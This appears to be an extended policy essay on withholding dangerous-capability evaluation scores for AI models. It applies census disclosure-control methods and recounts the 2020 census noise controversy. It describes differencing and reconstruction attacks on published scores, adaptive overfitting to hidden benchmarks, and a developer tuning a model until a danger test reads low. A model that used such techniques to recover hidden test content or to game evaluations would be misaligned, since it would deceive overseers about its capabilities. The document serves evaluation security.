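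Published results for an older model can also reveal a newer model's withheld scores. Suppose an earlier version solved only 4 of the 20 tasks in domain B at stage 3, and had the same scores as the new version everywhere else. Its total would be 65, and the developer could have published its full table without much risk. If the developer now publishes only the new total of 78 and says that all the improvement came in a single cell of domain B, readers can rule out stage 1, because 13 more tasks would raise its score from 12 to 25 out of 20. The new score must be either 19 at stage 2 or 17 at stage 3, and any hint about the stage would reveal which.

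Several organisations already publish results for the same models, and testers reuse their tests. The AI Security Institute ran "The Last Ones" again on a newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, twice as many as before. OpenAI, Irregular and the institute have all released cyber results for GPT-6 Astra. These results come from different tests, so readers can't subtract one from another. But a developer and an outside tester who both report on the same question set could easily repeat the auditor's mistake.

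Developers and testers therefore need to plan all releases about the same test together, including releases about later versions of the model. Subtraction would be safe if everyone who publishes agreed beforehand on a set of blocks and published only totals that cover whole blocks. Readers could then add and subtract these totals without ever getting a total for anything smaller than a block.

In the invented evaluation, each cell of stages 1 and 2 could be a separate block, and the three cells of stage 3 could form one larger block. The auditor could then leave out stage 3 and publish 54 out of 120 for the rest, but could not leave out only domain B's stage 3 cell. A reader who subtracted the published figure from the overall total would get 24 out of 60 for stage 3, but not how that score divides among the domains.

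The rule limits what an outside tester may publish, which is awkward when the tester is supposed to be independent. An auditor that found faulty questions in one cell would have good reason to recalculate the total without that cell, but could not publish the result. The auditor could still state how many questions were faulty and whether the developer's conclusion still holds. This limit seems reasonable, provided the developer agrees to the blocks before the test and cannot use them later to stop criticism.

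### Whether a verdict is enough

A developer could avoid differencing altogether by publishing only whether the model crossed a threshold, without any scores. This has some merit because an attacker learns neither the domain nor the stage. Most customers and legislators mainly want to know which protections a model needs, and many could not interpret a virology test score anyway. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* recommends that companies disclose at least a statement about thresholds set in advance, and that they consider publishing the raw scores too.

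The objection to publishing only a verdict is that readers have to trust it without evidence. Meta, for instance, wrote of its Llama 3.1 model that it had not detected "a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities". Readers could not tell from that sentence how much uplift Meta would have counted as meaningful, or how hard it had looked. The choice of threshold can matter more than the results. In the invented evaluation, the model has not crossed the threshold if that is the experts' overall score, with 78 tasks to their 90, but it has if the threshold is 75% in any one cell. A developer that does not publish its threshold could defend either verdict with the same table.

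A company's verdict on its own model is easier to believe when it is inconvenient for the company. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, which brings stricter safeguards, and the AI Security Institute tested the model independently. According to Constantin, the institute considers that its results support the rating. A company might exaggerate a model's dangerous abilities in order to impress customers, but it has stronger reasons to play them down. A report that a model crossed a threshold is therefore often informative without further detail, but a company that reports the threshold was not crossed needs to give supporting evidence.

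Most models that have not crossed a threshold have low scores, which the developer can publish. The decision is harder when a model beats experts on some tests but the developer still judges it to be below the threshold. The developer should then publish at least the rule it used to make that judgment, the number of tasks, the number of cells in which the model matched the experts, and the highest score, without saying which cell it came from. If it considers even those figures too dangerous to publish, it will have trouble explaining why the model has not crossed the threshold.

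## Adding noise, and what differential privacy protects

An agency that uses noise infusion publishes a figure for every cell of a table, but deliberately makes each figure slightly wrong. It can alter the individual records before adding them up, or change the true totals by random amounts. According to Dwork, the US Quarterly Workforce Indicators, a set of employment statistics, have used the first method since 2002.

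Noise makes differencing less reliable. In the earlier example, a reader subtracted an auditor's total of 61 from the developer's 78 and recovered the hidden 17. If noise had turned those totals into 63 and 76, the reader would have got 13 and could not have known how far off it was.

It is hard to judge by eye how much noise is enough. In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that small errors often give little protection, and their result led to a mathematical definition of privacy.

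### How attackers rebuild hidden records

Dinur and Nissim considered a database in which each record holds one secret, a yes or a no. An attacker can ask how many records in a chosen group have a yes, and gets answers with small errors. An attacker who gets too many answers that are too accurate can rebuild nearly all the secrets. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which every answer may be wrong by up to 5% of the size of the database, but an attacker who can ask about every possible group still recovers 80% of the secrets.

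The proof is short, and the invented evaluation can illustrate it. In this example, the secret is whether the model solved each of the 20 tasks in domain B at stage 3. The developer will say how many tasks the model solved in any group of these tasks, with an error of at most 1. The attacker looks for a list of solved and failed tasks that fits all the developer's answers.

Suppose a list wrongly marks three solved tasks as failed. The true count for those three tasks is 3, so the developer's answer was at least 2. But the list implies a count of 0, which fits only an answer of 1 or less, so the attacker rejects it. A list the attacker doesn't reject can wrongly mark at most two solved tasks as failed and at most two failed tasks as solved, so it is right about at least 16 of the 20 tasks.

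This attack needs an answer for each of about a million groups, far more than any report contains. Dinur and Nissim also found a faster attack that needs the number of questions to grow only in proportion to the number of records. It works if the errors are well below the square root of the number of records, which is about 13 for 180 tasks. A developer that broke down results by every combination of domain, stage, tool and question format might supply enough answers. The nine cells alone would not, because they don't overlap.

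Stopping reconstruction does not guarantee privacy. Cohen and colleagues describe an agency that answers every question using only a random half of its records. Nobody could rebuild the whole database, but the records in that half would have no real protection. Agencies therefore needed to define what they were trying to protect.

### The definition and the arithmetic

The definition now known as differential privacy dates from 2006, when Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, set it out under another name. It compares two databases, *x* and *x*′, that differ in a single record. A publishing method *M* is differentially private if, for every pair of this kind and every possible result *t*,

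Pr[*M*(*x*) = *t*] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[*M*(*x*′) = *t*]

Here exp(ε) is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power ε (epsilon). The contents of one record can make a published result more likely only by a limited factor, and ε sets that limit. A smaller ε gives more protection. The paper treats the value of ε as a policy decision that mathematics cannot settle.

If ε is 0.5, the two probabilities can differ by a factor of at most 1.65. Suppose a reader knows the model's result on every task except one, and thinks the model is equally likely to have solved or failed that one. After seeing the published figure, the reader can be at most 62% sure of the missing result. With an ε of 0.1 the limit is 52%, and with an ε of 5 it is 99%.

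To meet the definition, a publisher first works out the sensitivity of a figure, which is the most that one record can change it. A count of solved tasks has a sensitivity of 1. The publisher then adds a random number from the Laplace distribution, in which the probability density of an error *y* is

exp(−|*y*|/*b*) ÷ 2*b*

The scale *b* is the sensitivity divided by ε, and the standard deviation of the noise is about 1.4 times *b*. If one task changes the true count by 1, the probability density of any published figure changes by a factor of at most exp(1/*b*), which is exp(ε). The scale does not depend on the data, so the publisher can announce it without revealing anything about the records.

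Privacy loss adds up over releases. Ten releases about the same tasks, each with an ε of 0.5, have a combined ε of 5, which gives very little protection. For example, if a developer published the figure of 17 ten times with fresh noise of scale 2, a reader could average the ten results and cut the standard deviation of the error from 2.8 tasks to 0.9. A publisher therefore sets a limit on the total ε in advance, often called a privacy budget, and divides it among its releases.

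Each task in the invented table belongs to only one of the nine cells, so publishing all nine with an ε of 0.5 each uses up only 0.5 in total. But each task also counts towards a domain total, a stage total and the overall total. If the developer added separate noise to these totals at the same level, the whole table would use up 2. The developer could keep this at 0.5 by calculating the totals from the noisy cells, since arithmetic on published figures reveals nothing new.

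### Adding noise to the 17

With an ε of 0.5, the developer adds Laplace noise of scale 2 to the model's score of 17. The published figure falls to the experts' score of 10 or below only if the noise is −7 or less. The probability of that is exp(−7/2) ÷ 2, or about 1.5%, so readers can still be fairly sure that the model beat the experts. With noise of scale 10, the probability rises to about 25%.

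The table below also shows how much the noise slows down an attacker who tries the cells in order of their published scores.

| Scale of the noise | ε | Chance that the 17 appears as 10 or less | Chance of an error of more than 10 tasks | Attacker's average number of tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | No limit | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5% | 0.7% | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 12% | 14% | 2.3 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 25% | 37% | 3.3 |
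| No scores published | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply | 5 |

At scale 10, the noise has a standard deviation of 14 tasks, on a score that runs from 0 to 20. An official could learn almost nothing from a single cell. Adding up the cells would not help either, because the sum would have a standard deviation of 42, while the true total of 78 is only 12 below the experts' total of 90. The attacker would still find the strongest cell faster than by guessing.

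The same noise would hide a high score less well on a longer test. If domain B at stage 3 had 200 tasks and the model solved 170, noise of scale 2 would have a standard deviation of only 1.4 percentage points. This effect helps a census office, which can publish accurate figures for large populations while protecting each household, but it works against a developer trying to hide a high score.

### Why the hazard usually survives

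The example illustrates a general argument against relying on differential privacy for evaluation results. The method hides only what one record contributes, but the hazard usually lies in a total or in the content of the questions and answers.

Differential privacy protects only individual records, since its inventors designed it to let general findings through. Dwork and colleagues wrote in 2006 that it should not count as a breach of privacy if a database shows a link between smoking and heart disease and this improves someone's guess about a particular smoker's health. NIST, the US standards agency, takes the same view of the method's purpose in its *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2025), which address the risk to individuals whose information appears in a dataset.

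A publisher can extend the protection to a group of records by adding more noise. Hiding the seven-task difference between scores of 17 and 10 with an ε of 0.5 requires noise of scale 14. That noise has a standard deviation of about 20 tasks, as large as the whole range of possible scores. *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms* (Chen and Ohrimenko, 2022) finds that group protection generally leaves useful figures only when the group is small compared with the dataset.

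Sometimes the hazard lies in a single result rather than in a total or in the questions. Suppose a model completes a simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, and no earlier model has done so. Noise of scale 2 would hide that alarming success well, because a 1 and a 0 would look nearly alike. But it would also hide the success from officials, who may need to know about it more than anything else in the report.

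The result on a single task can also be sensitive if the task is public and describes a step known to hold attackers back. A developer would not publish that result, but readers might reconstruct it from detailed breakdowns. Differential privacy would be useful here, for instance if the developer let approved researchers query its results in any combination.

Adding noise to a score does not hide the text of the questions, which can reach outsiders by routes unrelated to the published results. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) checked 20 benchmarks in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* and found that some base models (models before their later rounds of training) could reproduce complete questions and reference answers that were not in their input.

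The argument therefore holds for most results that worry developers. The exceptions matter mainly when one person's data or one question needs protection.

### Protecting volunteers

Volunteers in an uplift trial are in much the same position as people who answer a census. They might not want an employer to know that they did badly, or anyone to know that they did very well at a task related to weapons. Differential privacy protects them without hiding the trial's main finding.

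The virology trial described earlier found average scores of 0.27 without the model and 0.68 with it. Suppose a similar trial had 25 people in each group and scored each person from 0 to 1. One person could change a group's average by at most 0.04, so an ε of 1 would require Laplace noise of scale 0.04 on each average. This noise would add error with a standard deviation of 0.08 to the uplift of 0.41. Readers could still see that the model helped a lot, but nobody could be sure how any one volunteer did.

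The method fails for very small panels. If two chemists rate a model from 0 to 4, either can change the average by 2, so the same ε requires noise of scale 2. That much noise would make the published average nearly useless. It would be better to leave the average out, or to ask the chemists whether they mind their ratings being public.

### Protecting hidden test questions

Repeated scoring can also leak information about private questions. A developer that repeatedly tests and changes a model can gradually fit it to the hidden questions without reading them, so the model's score rises faster than its ability.

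Developers may get many chances to learn about hidden test tasks from their scores. Four competitions between 2020 and 2024 used the same 100 hidden tasks from ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles for measuring AI reasoning, and the organisers gave out roughly 10,000 scores on them. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) warns that participants can work out features of the hidden tasks by watching how their scores change as they alter their entries. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) recommends larger hidden sets, one for interim scores and another for the final ranking.

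Differential privacy offers a way to reuse a single hidden set of questions. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes an algorithm called Thresholdout, which compares a model's score on the developer's own practice questions with its score on the hidden ones. If the two scores are close, the developer learns only that. If they differ, the developer receives the hidden-set score with noise added.

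This works because the feedback hardly depends on any one hidden question, so a developer cannot use it to tune a model to particular questions. The number of checks that Thresholdout can safely handle grows exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as the developer does not overfit too often. A government institute that tests every version of a model on the same private questions could use a similar method, though a set of 20 questions would be far too small.

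Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, achieve a similar aim without adding noise. Their leaderboard publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and rounds it to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a margin of 5 percentage points, a team that scored 50%, 53%, 48% and 57% would see 50%, 50%, 50% and 55%, so it could not learn anything from the small rises and falls.

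The method combines suppression and rounding, and can handle a very large number of entries. The bound on its error falls with the cube root of the number of questions, so halving the bound requires about eight times as many questions.

The Ladder is less reliable when a leaderboard reports several scores, as a nine-cell table does, because a model can then set a record in many ways. Allouah and Duchi (2026) prove in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that in the worst case the number of questions needed grows exponentially with the number of criteria. They also attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting thousands of random combinations of two existing models and using the feedback to build a final entry.

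When the leaderboard showed per-task scores for any entry that no earlier entry had beaten on every task, the attacker's final entry ranked first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 95% of trials. This happened in 49% of trials when the leaderboard showed only new records in the overall score. Allouah and Duchi do not claim that ordinary development does this much damage, and earlier research on more than a hundred machine-learning competitions found little severe overfitting.

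Competitors on a leaderboard want high scores, but a developer whose model is being tested for dangerous abilities may want a low one, and could adjust the model until the hidden test no longer shows a danger. The Ladder would not reveal those falling scores, because it publishes only improvements. But it would still show the earlier, higher score as the best so far, which is useful to an official who wants to know the most the developer's models have been able to do.

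None of these methods helps if the questions leak. To test a model that runs on a company's servers, an evaluator has to send the questions to that company. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the 120 tasks sent this way as only "semi-private" and keeps another 120 fully private. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) keeps this division and makes the public set a small demonstration that does not represent everything in the private sets. Evaluators of dangerous abilities have more reason to take these precautions, since a leaked question could help an attacker as well as spoil the test.

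### Hiding a fact about a whole dataset

Some researchers have tried to protect the kind of fact that differential privacy does not protect. Chen and Ohrimenko mention Lebanon, which has not held a national census since 1932 because the balance between its religious communities is sensitive. The Lebanese government's problem is similar to an AI developer's because the government wants to hide a total.

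One approach, Pufferfish privacy, relies on an expert to list the secrets and describe what an attacker might already believe about how the data arose. Chen and Ohrimenko use a similar approach, distribution privacy. The publisher names pairs of situations that readers must not be able to tell apart, such as a population in which 45% of people have high incomes and one in which 55% do. The publisher then adds enough noise to make the published results about equally likely in both. The guarantee depends on how well the expert described the possible situations.

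Chen and Ohrimenko tested this on records from the 1994 US census. They published five statistics about groups of 100 people, including average age and the number of women, and tried to hide whether 45% or 55% of each group earned more than $50,000. Without protection, an attacker using the five statistics guessed correctly 75% of the time. With an ε of 0.1, the attacker guessed correctly only slightly more than half the time.

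The price was high. The table gives the combined error across the five statistics, two of which were counts that could not exceed 100.

| Method | Error at ε = 0.2 | Error at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy for the whole group | 7,395 | 1,540 |
| Distribution privacy, basic version | 177 | 35 |
| Distribution privacy, with stronger assumptions about the data | 70 | 13 |

Distribution privacy is far better than the crude alternative, but even an error of 35 would make some of these statistics hard to use. At an ε of 0.1, where the attack failed, the errors would be larger than any in the table for the same method.

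The experiment was also easier than the developer's problem. The researchers wanted to publish other statistics that only gave clues to the secret, whereas an official reading the invented evaluation wants the secret itself. Under any mathematical framework, noise that stops an attacker from telling a 17 from a 10 also stops the official. A developer could still use distribution privacy when it withholds a score but publishes related figures, such as the average cost per task, from which readers might otherwise guess the score.

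Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Summary Statistic Privacy in Data Sharing*, measure the danger more directly, as the chance that the best-placed attacker guesses the secret to within a chosen margin. They note that the usual noise averages zero, so an attacker can still make an unbiased estimate of a hidden mean. They also prove lower limits on how much a publisher must distort the data for a given level of protection.

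Their own method coarsens the possible values by putting them into bins. In several cases they prove that it comes within a small factor of the best possible trade-off. Suppose an attacker wants to guess the score of 17 to within 1 and considers every score in the published range equally likely. If the developer publishes "15 to 20", the attacker's best guess succeeds half the time. Widening the range to "9 to 20" cuts this to a quarter, but an official can no longer tell whether the model beat the experts.

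### Whether a safety report should contain deliberate errors

The US Commerce Department cited accuracy and objectivity as the reasons for its order banning noise, and critics of noise in the 2020 census made similar complaints. Deliberate errors seem even worse in a safety report, since a government might restrict a model because of one figure.

The best reply is that a developer that states the scale of the noise isn't deceiving anyone. Evaluation scores already contain random error, and noise of a known size is easier to allow for than most of it. On a 20-task test, a score of 17 has a standard deviation of about 1.6 tasks from chance in the choice of tasks. Adding noise of scale 2 raises this to about 3.2. A statistician who knows the scale can calculate the wider margin of error exactly, which is impossible when the error comes from weak elicitation or a faulty answer key.

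But the extra error would often make readers misjudge the borderline cells, and it would rarely hide the really dangerous one. At scale 2, the 12 in domain B at stage 1 would have an 18% chance of appearing as 10 or less, and the 9 in domain A at stage 2 would have about a 30% chance of appearing as more than 10.

Publishing the noise level also helps only readers who know how to account for it. Desfontaines, who supports differential privacy, says that openness about noise in census figures made their inaccuracy "impossible to ignore" and forced demographers to change how they worked. Journalists and legislators are less likely to adjust. Noise of scale 2 would turn the score of 17 into 20 or more about 11% of the time, and some journalists and legislators would probably then report a perfect score.

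A dishonest developer could also generate the noise again and again until it liked the result. It would take 66 attempts on average to get the 17 down to 10 or below, and a computer could do that in an instant. Readers couldn't detect this even if the developer truthfully published the scale of the noise. An outside body could prevent it by generating the noise itself, but it would need to see or control the release.

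Adding noise is reasonable for figures about volunteers and for feedback from hidden tests, provided the publisher states how much noise it added, but it is a poor choice for the score that decides whether a model is dangerous. A developer that does not want to publish an exact score of 17 would do better to report "15 to 20", because that range is true and involves no random draw that the developer could repeat to get a more favorable result.

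## The dispute over noise in the US census

For about 30 years, the US Census Bureau altered some census records before publishing them, and few people protested. For the 2020 census it switched to differential privacy, which has a firmer mathematical basis, and told the public far more about what it was doing. Scholars objected, Alabama sued, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department, which oversees the Bureau, banned noise altogether. AI developers have little reason to add noise to their scores, but they could lose public trust in a similar way if they withhold detail by any other method.

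### Swapping households in secret

Starting with the 1990 census, the Bureau protected its tables by swapping. Suppose a census block, the smallest area for which the Bureau publishes figures, had one Hispanic household of two adults and three children. A reader of the block's tables could learn a lot about that family. Before producing the tables, the Bureau's software would find a household elsewhere with the same number of adults and children and exchange the two households' locations in the file. The 2010 tables gave the number of people and adults that the Bureau had counted in each block, but some of the races and ages came from households in other blocks.

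The Bureau disclosed that it swapped records and focused on households at high risk of identification. It kept the share of swapped households secret because an attacker who knew the share could judge how far to trust any one record. Users therefore could not calculate how much error swapping had added, and many treated the published figures as the true counts.

### The attack on the 2010 tables

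The Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, nearly 500 for each resident. Dinur and Nissim's work suggested that this was too many, so a team under Abowd, the Bureau's chief scientist, tried a reconstruction attack on the Bureau's own tables. The team's software used about 6 billion of the statistics and searched, for every block, for a list of people, each with a sex, age, race and ethnicity, that fitted all the tables at once.

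The rebuilt records had no names, so the team looked for people of the same sex and age on the same block in commercial databases, which include names. A match would give an attacker a named person's supposed race and ethnicity, and the team checked these against the confidential census records. Abowd reported the results in a court declaration in 2021.

| Result of the Bureau's attack | Share of the 2010 population |
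|---|---|
| Rebuilt records that were right on block, sex, age, race and ethnicity | 46% |
| The same, if the age could be wrong by one year | 71% |
| Records that the team could link to a name in commercial data | 45% (138 million people) |
| Links that were correct | 17% (52 million people) |
| Correct links if the attacker had names and ages as good as the Bureau's own | 58% (179 million people) |

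The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper replied that the Bureau had not checked how many matches would occur by chance, and compared its experiment to a clinical trial without a control group. If residents were equally likely to be any of 80 ages and either sex, a made-up person would match the age and sex of at least one real resident by chance 27% of the time on a block of 50 people, and 71% of the time on a block of 200.

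Ruggles and Van Riper ran a more realistic simulation, in which made-up people matched someone on their block by age and sex about 53% of the time. When they also gave everyone the block's most common race and ethnicity, about 41% matched on all four characteristics, not far below the Bureau's 46%. Also, by the Bureau's own figures, only 52 million of the 138 million links were correct, so an attacker who trusted a link would usually have been wrong.

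Abowd and colleagues answered with a harder test in *The 2010 Census Confidentiality Protections Failed, Here's How and Why* (2023). They showed that, with ages grouped into bands, an attacker could prove from published tables alone that the rebuilt records were exact for 70% of blocks, which had 97 million residents. They then looked at 3.4 million people in those blocks whose race or ethnicity was not the most common one on their block, so guessing the most common answer would have been wrong for all of them. The attack inferred these people's race and ethnicity with 95% accuracy.

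Ruggles and Van Riper were right that the first headline figures proved little. The 2023 test is much better evidence of a real weakness, although it concerns only about 1% of the population. Those people need protection most, because they stand out. Critics still doubted that the danger justified adding noise, since neighbours often know a person's race already and nobody had documented an outsider using the tables in this way. In 2024, Ruggles was still arguing that the Bureau's new system had damaged the data for little benefit.

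### How the 2020 system worked

The Bureau replaced swapping with the TopDown algorithm, which added random noise to counts at every level from the nation down to the block. The algorithm then adjusted the results so that every count was a whole number, none was negative, and the counts for smaller areas added up to those for larger ones.

The Bureau left three kinds of count exact: the total population of each state, which determines its seats in the House of Representatives; the number of housing units in each block; and the number of prisons, student halls and similar facilities of each type in each block. The noise could change the published populations of towns, counties and blocks. This was new to users, because swapping had not changed block populations.

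For the figures that states use to redraw electoral districts, the Bureau set ε, the limit on privacy loss, at 19.61 in total, with 17.14 of that for data about people. An ε of 17.14 is very high. By the definition of differential privacy, it would let one person's record make a published result about 28 million times as likely. The limit describes the worst case for an attacker who combines every release, and the Bureau relied partly on tests in which reconstruction attacks on the new figures worked badly. Still, critics could reasonably ask whether the Bureau had accepted visible errors in return for a weak formal guarantee.

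The Bureau's adjustments after adding the noise caused a separate problem. Suppose nobody of a certain ethnic group lives on a block, and the Bureau adds Laplace noise of scale 2 to that count. Half the time the result is negative and the Bureau raises it to zero, but it keeps the positive results, so the group appears to have one member on average. The totals still have to add up, so larger groups lose people to offset the extra ones.

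### What the critics found, and later tests

Kenny and co-authors (2021) tested how an earlier version of the system, with an ε of 12.2, would affect the drawing of electoral districts. They found that it tended to undercount racially or politically mixed places, which could bias new districts in unpredictable ways. Courts expect congressional districts to have almost exactly equal populations, and the noise made it impossible to check whether they did. The researchers could still predict people's race well by combining the noisy figures with surnames.

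Six weeks after releasing that version, the Bureau raised ε from 12.2 to 19.61, which reduced the noise, and said the change met many of the users' concerns. It also had a good answer on surnames, because differential privacy doesn't try to stop people from drawing conclusions from general patterns. In a separate 2021 study, Cohen, Duchin and co-authors found that mapmakers could still balance districts tolerably well and detect racially polarised voting.

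Alabama sued in March 2021 to stop the Bureau from using the method, arguing that states were entitled to real counts for redistricting, and 16 other states supported the suit. A three-judge federal panel refused to intervene in June, mainly because the Bureau had not yet published the figures. Alabama dropped the case in September, before the court had ruled on whether the noise was lawful.

In 2024, Kenny and most of the same co-authors ran the fairest test of both sides' claims by comparing the new system with swapping. They concluded that the two methods were about equally accurate, and that either method's errors were generally no larger than other errors in the census, though they could be substantial in places with few people. By then the Bureau had released its noisy measurements (the figures before adjustment) for the 2010 census as well. These came from unswapped records, so outsiders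 could finally estimate how much error swapping had caused.

On this evidence, the 2021 warnings of serious damage to redistricting were too strong for the final system. Users of the Bureau's data had also been working with errors of a similar size since at least 2010.

### Why visible noise upset people

danah boyd and Jayshree Sarathy, who study technology and society, offered an explanation in *Differential Perspectives* (2022), based on fieldwork among the people involved. They argued that the census depends on a shared belief that its figures are simply facts. Everyone close to the work knows better. The Bureau misses some people, counts others twice and fills in answers for households that never respond. Its own follow-up survey estimated that the 2020 census had undercounted Hispanic residents by about 5%, which is a far bigger error than the noise causes in any large area. But users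 could ignore such errors because nothing in the tables drew attention to them.

The Census Bureau announced that differential privacy would change nearly every figure, and some blocks then appeared to contain children but no adults. When the Bureau released demonstration data in 2019, users compared them with the published 2010 tables and counted every difference as damage, even though the Bureau had already altered the 2010 tables by swapping records. According to boyd and Sarathy, better communication alone would not have restored the lost trust, because people would first have had to accept that census figures were never exact.

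This explains much of the anger, but users also had practical complaints. They had lost exact block populations, the early demonstration data contained real distortions, and nobody could tell a town clerk whether the town's figure was too high or too low. Some of the anger was political. Beecher Local's *Census Bureau plans 2030 count as 2020 lawsuit continues* (2026) quotes an opponent who wrote that the government had replaced real communities with "statistical fiction".

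### The order of June 2026

The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (Department Administrative Order 216-26, 2026) took effect on 4 June. It applies to all statistical products that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis release and ranks the permitted methods.

| Method | How the order defines it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Coarsening | Reducing the detail of published statistics, for instance by rounding, grouping or giving ranges | Preferred for every product |
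| Suppression | Expressly redacting certain values | A last resort, for cases where the law forbids coarsening or where coarsening would largely defeat a product's accuracy or usefulness |
| Noise infusion | Modifying a dataset by adding random values to some entries | Forbidden |

The order does not override any law, so the Bureau must still protect respondents as Title 13 requires, but it has fewer ways to do so.

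In August the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* clarified that noise includes swapping and synthetic data (artificial records that imitate the patterns in real ones). The ban therefore covers both the old method, which users had accepted, and the new one, which they had disputed. Bureau staff may still use noise in conference papers and journal articles that carry a disclaimer, and the order does not affect figures that are already public.

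The line between the permitted and forbidden methods is not entirely clear. *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026) reports that the Bureau will still allow probabilistic rounding. A count of 17, for example, would become 15 with a probability of 60% and 20 with a probability of 40%, which averages to 17. The published figure is still wrong by a random amount, much as it is when noise is added. *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (Hart, 2026) adds that the Bureau has excluded this method from the 2030 census and must approve every other use.

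Bureau leaders defended the order at a statistics conference in Boston on 2 August. George Cook, the acting director, said it was meant to commit the Bureau to "disseminate more or less what it's collected". Officials said that noise changes figures in ways that are hard to explain to users and that the department wanted to maintain public trust. They also argued that people can notice and allow for a gap or a range more easily than noise. According to Jarosz and colleagues, who attended, the officials supported this with anecdotes but no solid research.

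The argument about visibility is good, and it applies to AI reports too. The argument about accuracy depends on what "accurate" means. Suppose 100 blocks each contain two members of a small ethnic group. If the Bureau rounds each figure to the nearest 5, it publishes 100 zeros, which add up to 0 instead of 200. If it adds Laplace noise of scale 2 to each figure and leaves the results unadjusted, almost every figure is wrong, but the sum is 200 with a standard deviation of only about 28. The Bureau could publish a separate total for those blocks, but not for every area that some user might need. *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026), by APDU, an association of public data users, also argues that modern methods are often more accurate than rounding.

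Dwork and her co-signatories predict that banning noise will make the statistics less useful, weaken protection, or both. They point out that statisticians developed noise because users wanted ever more local detail, which coarsening and suppression could not safely provide. The Bureau could already choose coarsening, so the ban removes an option without adding one. It can improve matters only if the Bureau had been choosing badly, or if, as the order's defenders more or less believe, people get more value from figures they understand than from more detailed ones.

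Many objections concern how the department made the decision. Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) calls the order highly unusual because it took effect at once, without public comment, and overrode the agencies' technical expertise. The Bureau says it gave the department technical guidance. According to Brookings' *What's the noise?*, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked whether the department had enough evidence and had consulted experts.

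Critics also suspect a political motive. Dwork and her co-signatories cite an explainer in which the Center for Renewing America, a group founded by the White House budget director, complained that differential privacy would make it impossible to learn individuals' citizenship status even if the census asked about it. Title 13 requires the Census Bureau to conceal such individual answers. Officials denied that the order had political aims, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026). The public's discomfort with visible noise made the ban much easier to defend.

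### What had changed by December 2026

The clearest effect so far has been on the American Community Survey, a large annual survey and the only source of local figures on most of its subjects, including income and housing. The Bureau publishes one set of estimates based on a single year of answers and another, for smaller places, based on five years of answers.

On 4 August the Census Bureau (2026) announced that it had no date yet for the one-year estimates because it was still looking for a way to comply with the order, but that it hoped to publish them later in the year. Data users called this an indefinite delay. In September The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations, wrote to the commerce secretary and blamed the order for the delay. The estimates came out on 29 October and were the survey's first under the new policy (Census State Data Centers, 2026).

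| Survey estimates | Usual month | Previous edition | Latest edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year | September | 11 September 2025 | 29 October 2026 |
| Five-year | December | 29 January 2026 | January 2027 (planned) |

The usual months come from training slides by FDLP (2026), the government's library programme, and the previous dates come from the Census Bureau's *2024 Data Release Schedule*. The one-year estimates were about seven weeks later than the year before, and the Bureau linked the uncertainty over their date to the order. In a statement of 4 December, the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working towards releasing the five-year estimates in January 2027. That is later than usual but about the same as last time, and the Bureau gave no reason, so there is not yet good reason to count it as an effect of the ban.

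It is less clear whether the October release lost detail. The Census Bureau (2026) kept its population thresholds at 65,000 for the main one-year estimates and 20,000 for a supplementary set, so places of the same sizes still qualify, but the tables themselves could still contain less detail.

The five-year estimates will change gradually, because the next edition will combine four years of data protected by the old methods with one year protected by the new ones. Hart expects the first fully compliant edition in 2029, but Jarosz and colleagues describe it as the edition for 2029, which would cover 2025 to 2029 and normally appear at the end of 2030.

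Accounts of the August conference differ on whether any data will disappear. Hart, who attended, reports an explicit assurance that no statistical product would end. Talking Points Memo, working from attendees' notes, reports that officials confirmed the loss of entire datasets. The two accounts may partly describe the same thing, if a product survives with fewer tables. The Bureau's own warning of less data and less detail for small areas and groups supports that reading. For a sense of scale, APDU notes that 33 counties in Kansas have fewer than 4,000 inhabitants.

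The order affects other products unevenly. Most of the Bureau's economic indicators already relied on suppression and will hardly change. A set of employment statistics will keep its noise for now, because agreements with about a dozen states require it. The Bureau of Economic Analysis began to apply the order within a week, in a release on foreign investment.

The 2030 census faces the largest changes. The Census Bureau has marked its earlier plan, *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program*, as no longer current. It plans to release demonstration data in mid-2027 and use public comments in its 2028 decisions. Officials warned in August that the last redistricting file without noise dates from 1980. That file had less detail on race, no count of voting-age people, and block figures for only some areas.

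Jarosz and colleagues say that leaked planning documents also cite the order as a reason to stop asking about race and ethnicity in 2030. Hardy (2026) wrote in *Counted* in October that the White House budget office was separately reviewing a citizenship question and a change in whom the census counts as a resident. It may therefore be hard to tell later which losses the ban on noise caused.

### Lessons for reports on AI models

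One lesson is to publish the method, even though openness doesn't guarantee trust. The Bureau was more open about differential privacy than about swapping, yet differential privacy drew far more criticism. But openness let outsiders test the system, and their tests eventually showed that some early fears were exaggerated. An AI developer can safely publish the widths of its ranges or a rule that it will withhold all stage 3 scores. It should be more careful about publishing a rule that depends on the results, because readers who know the rule can tell what a missing score means.

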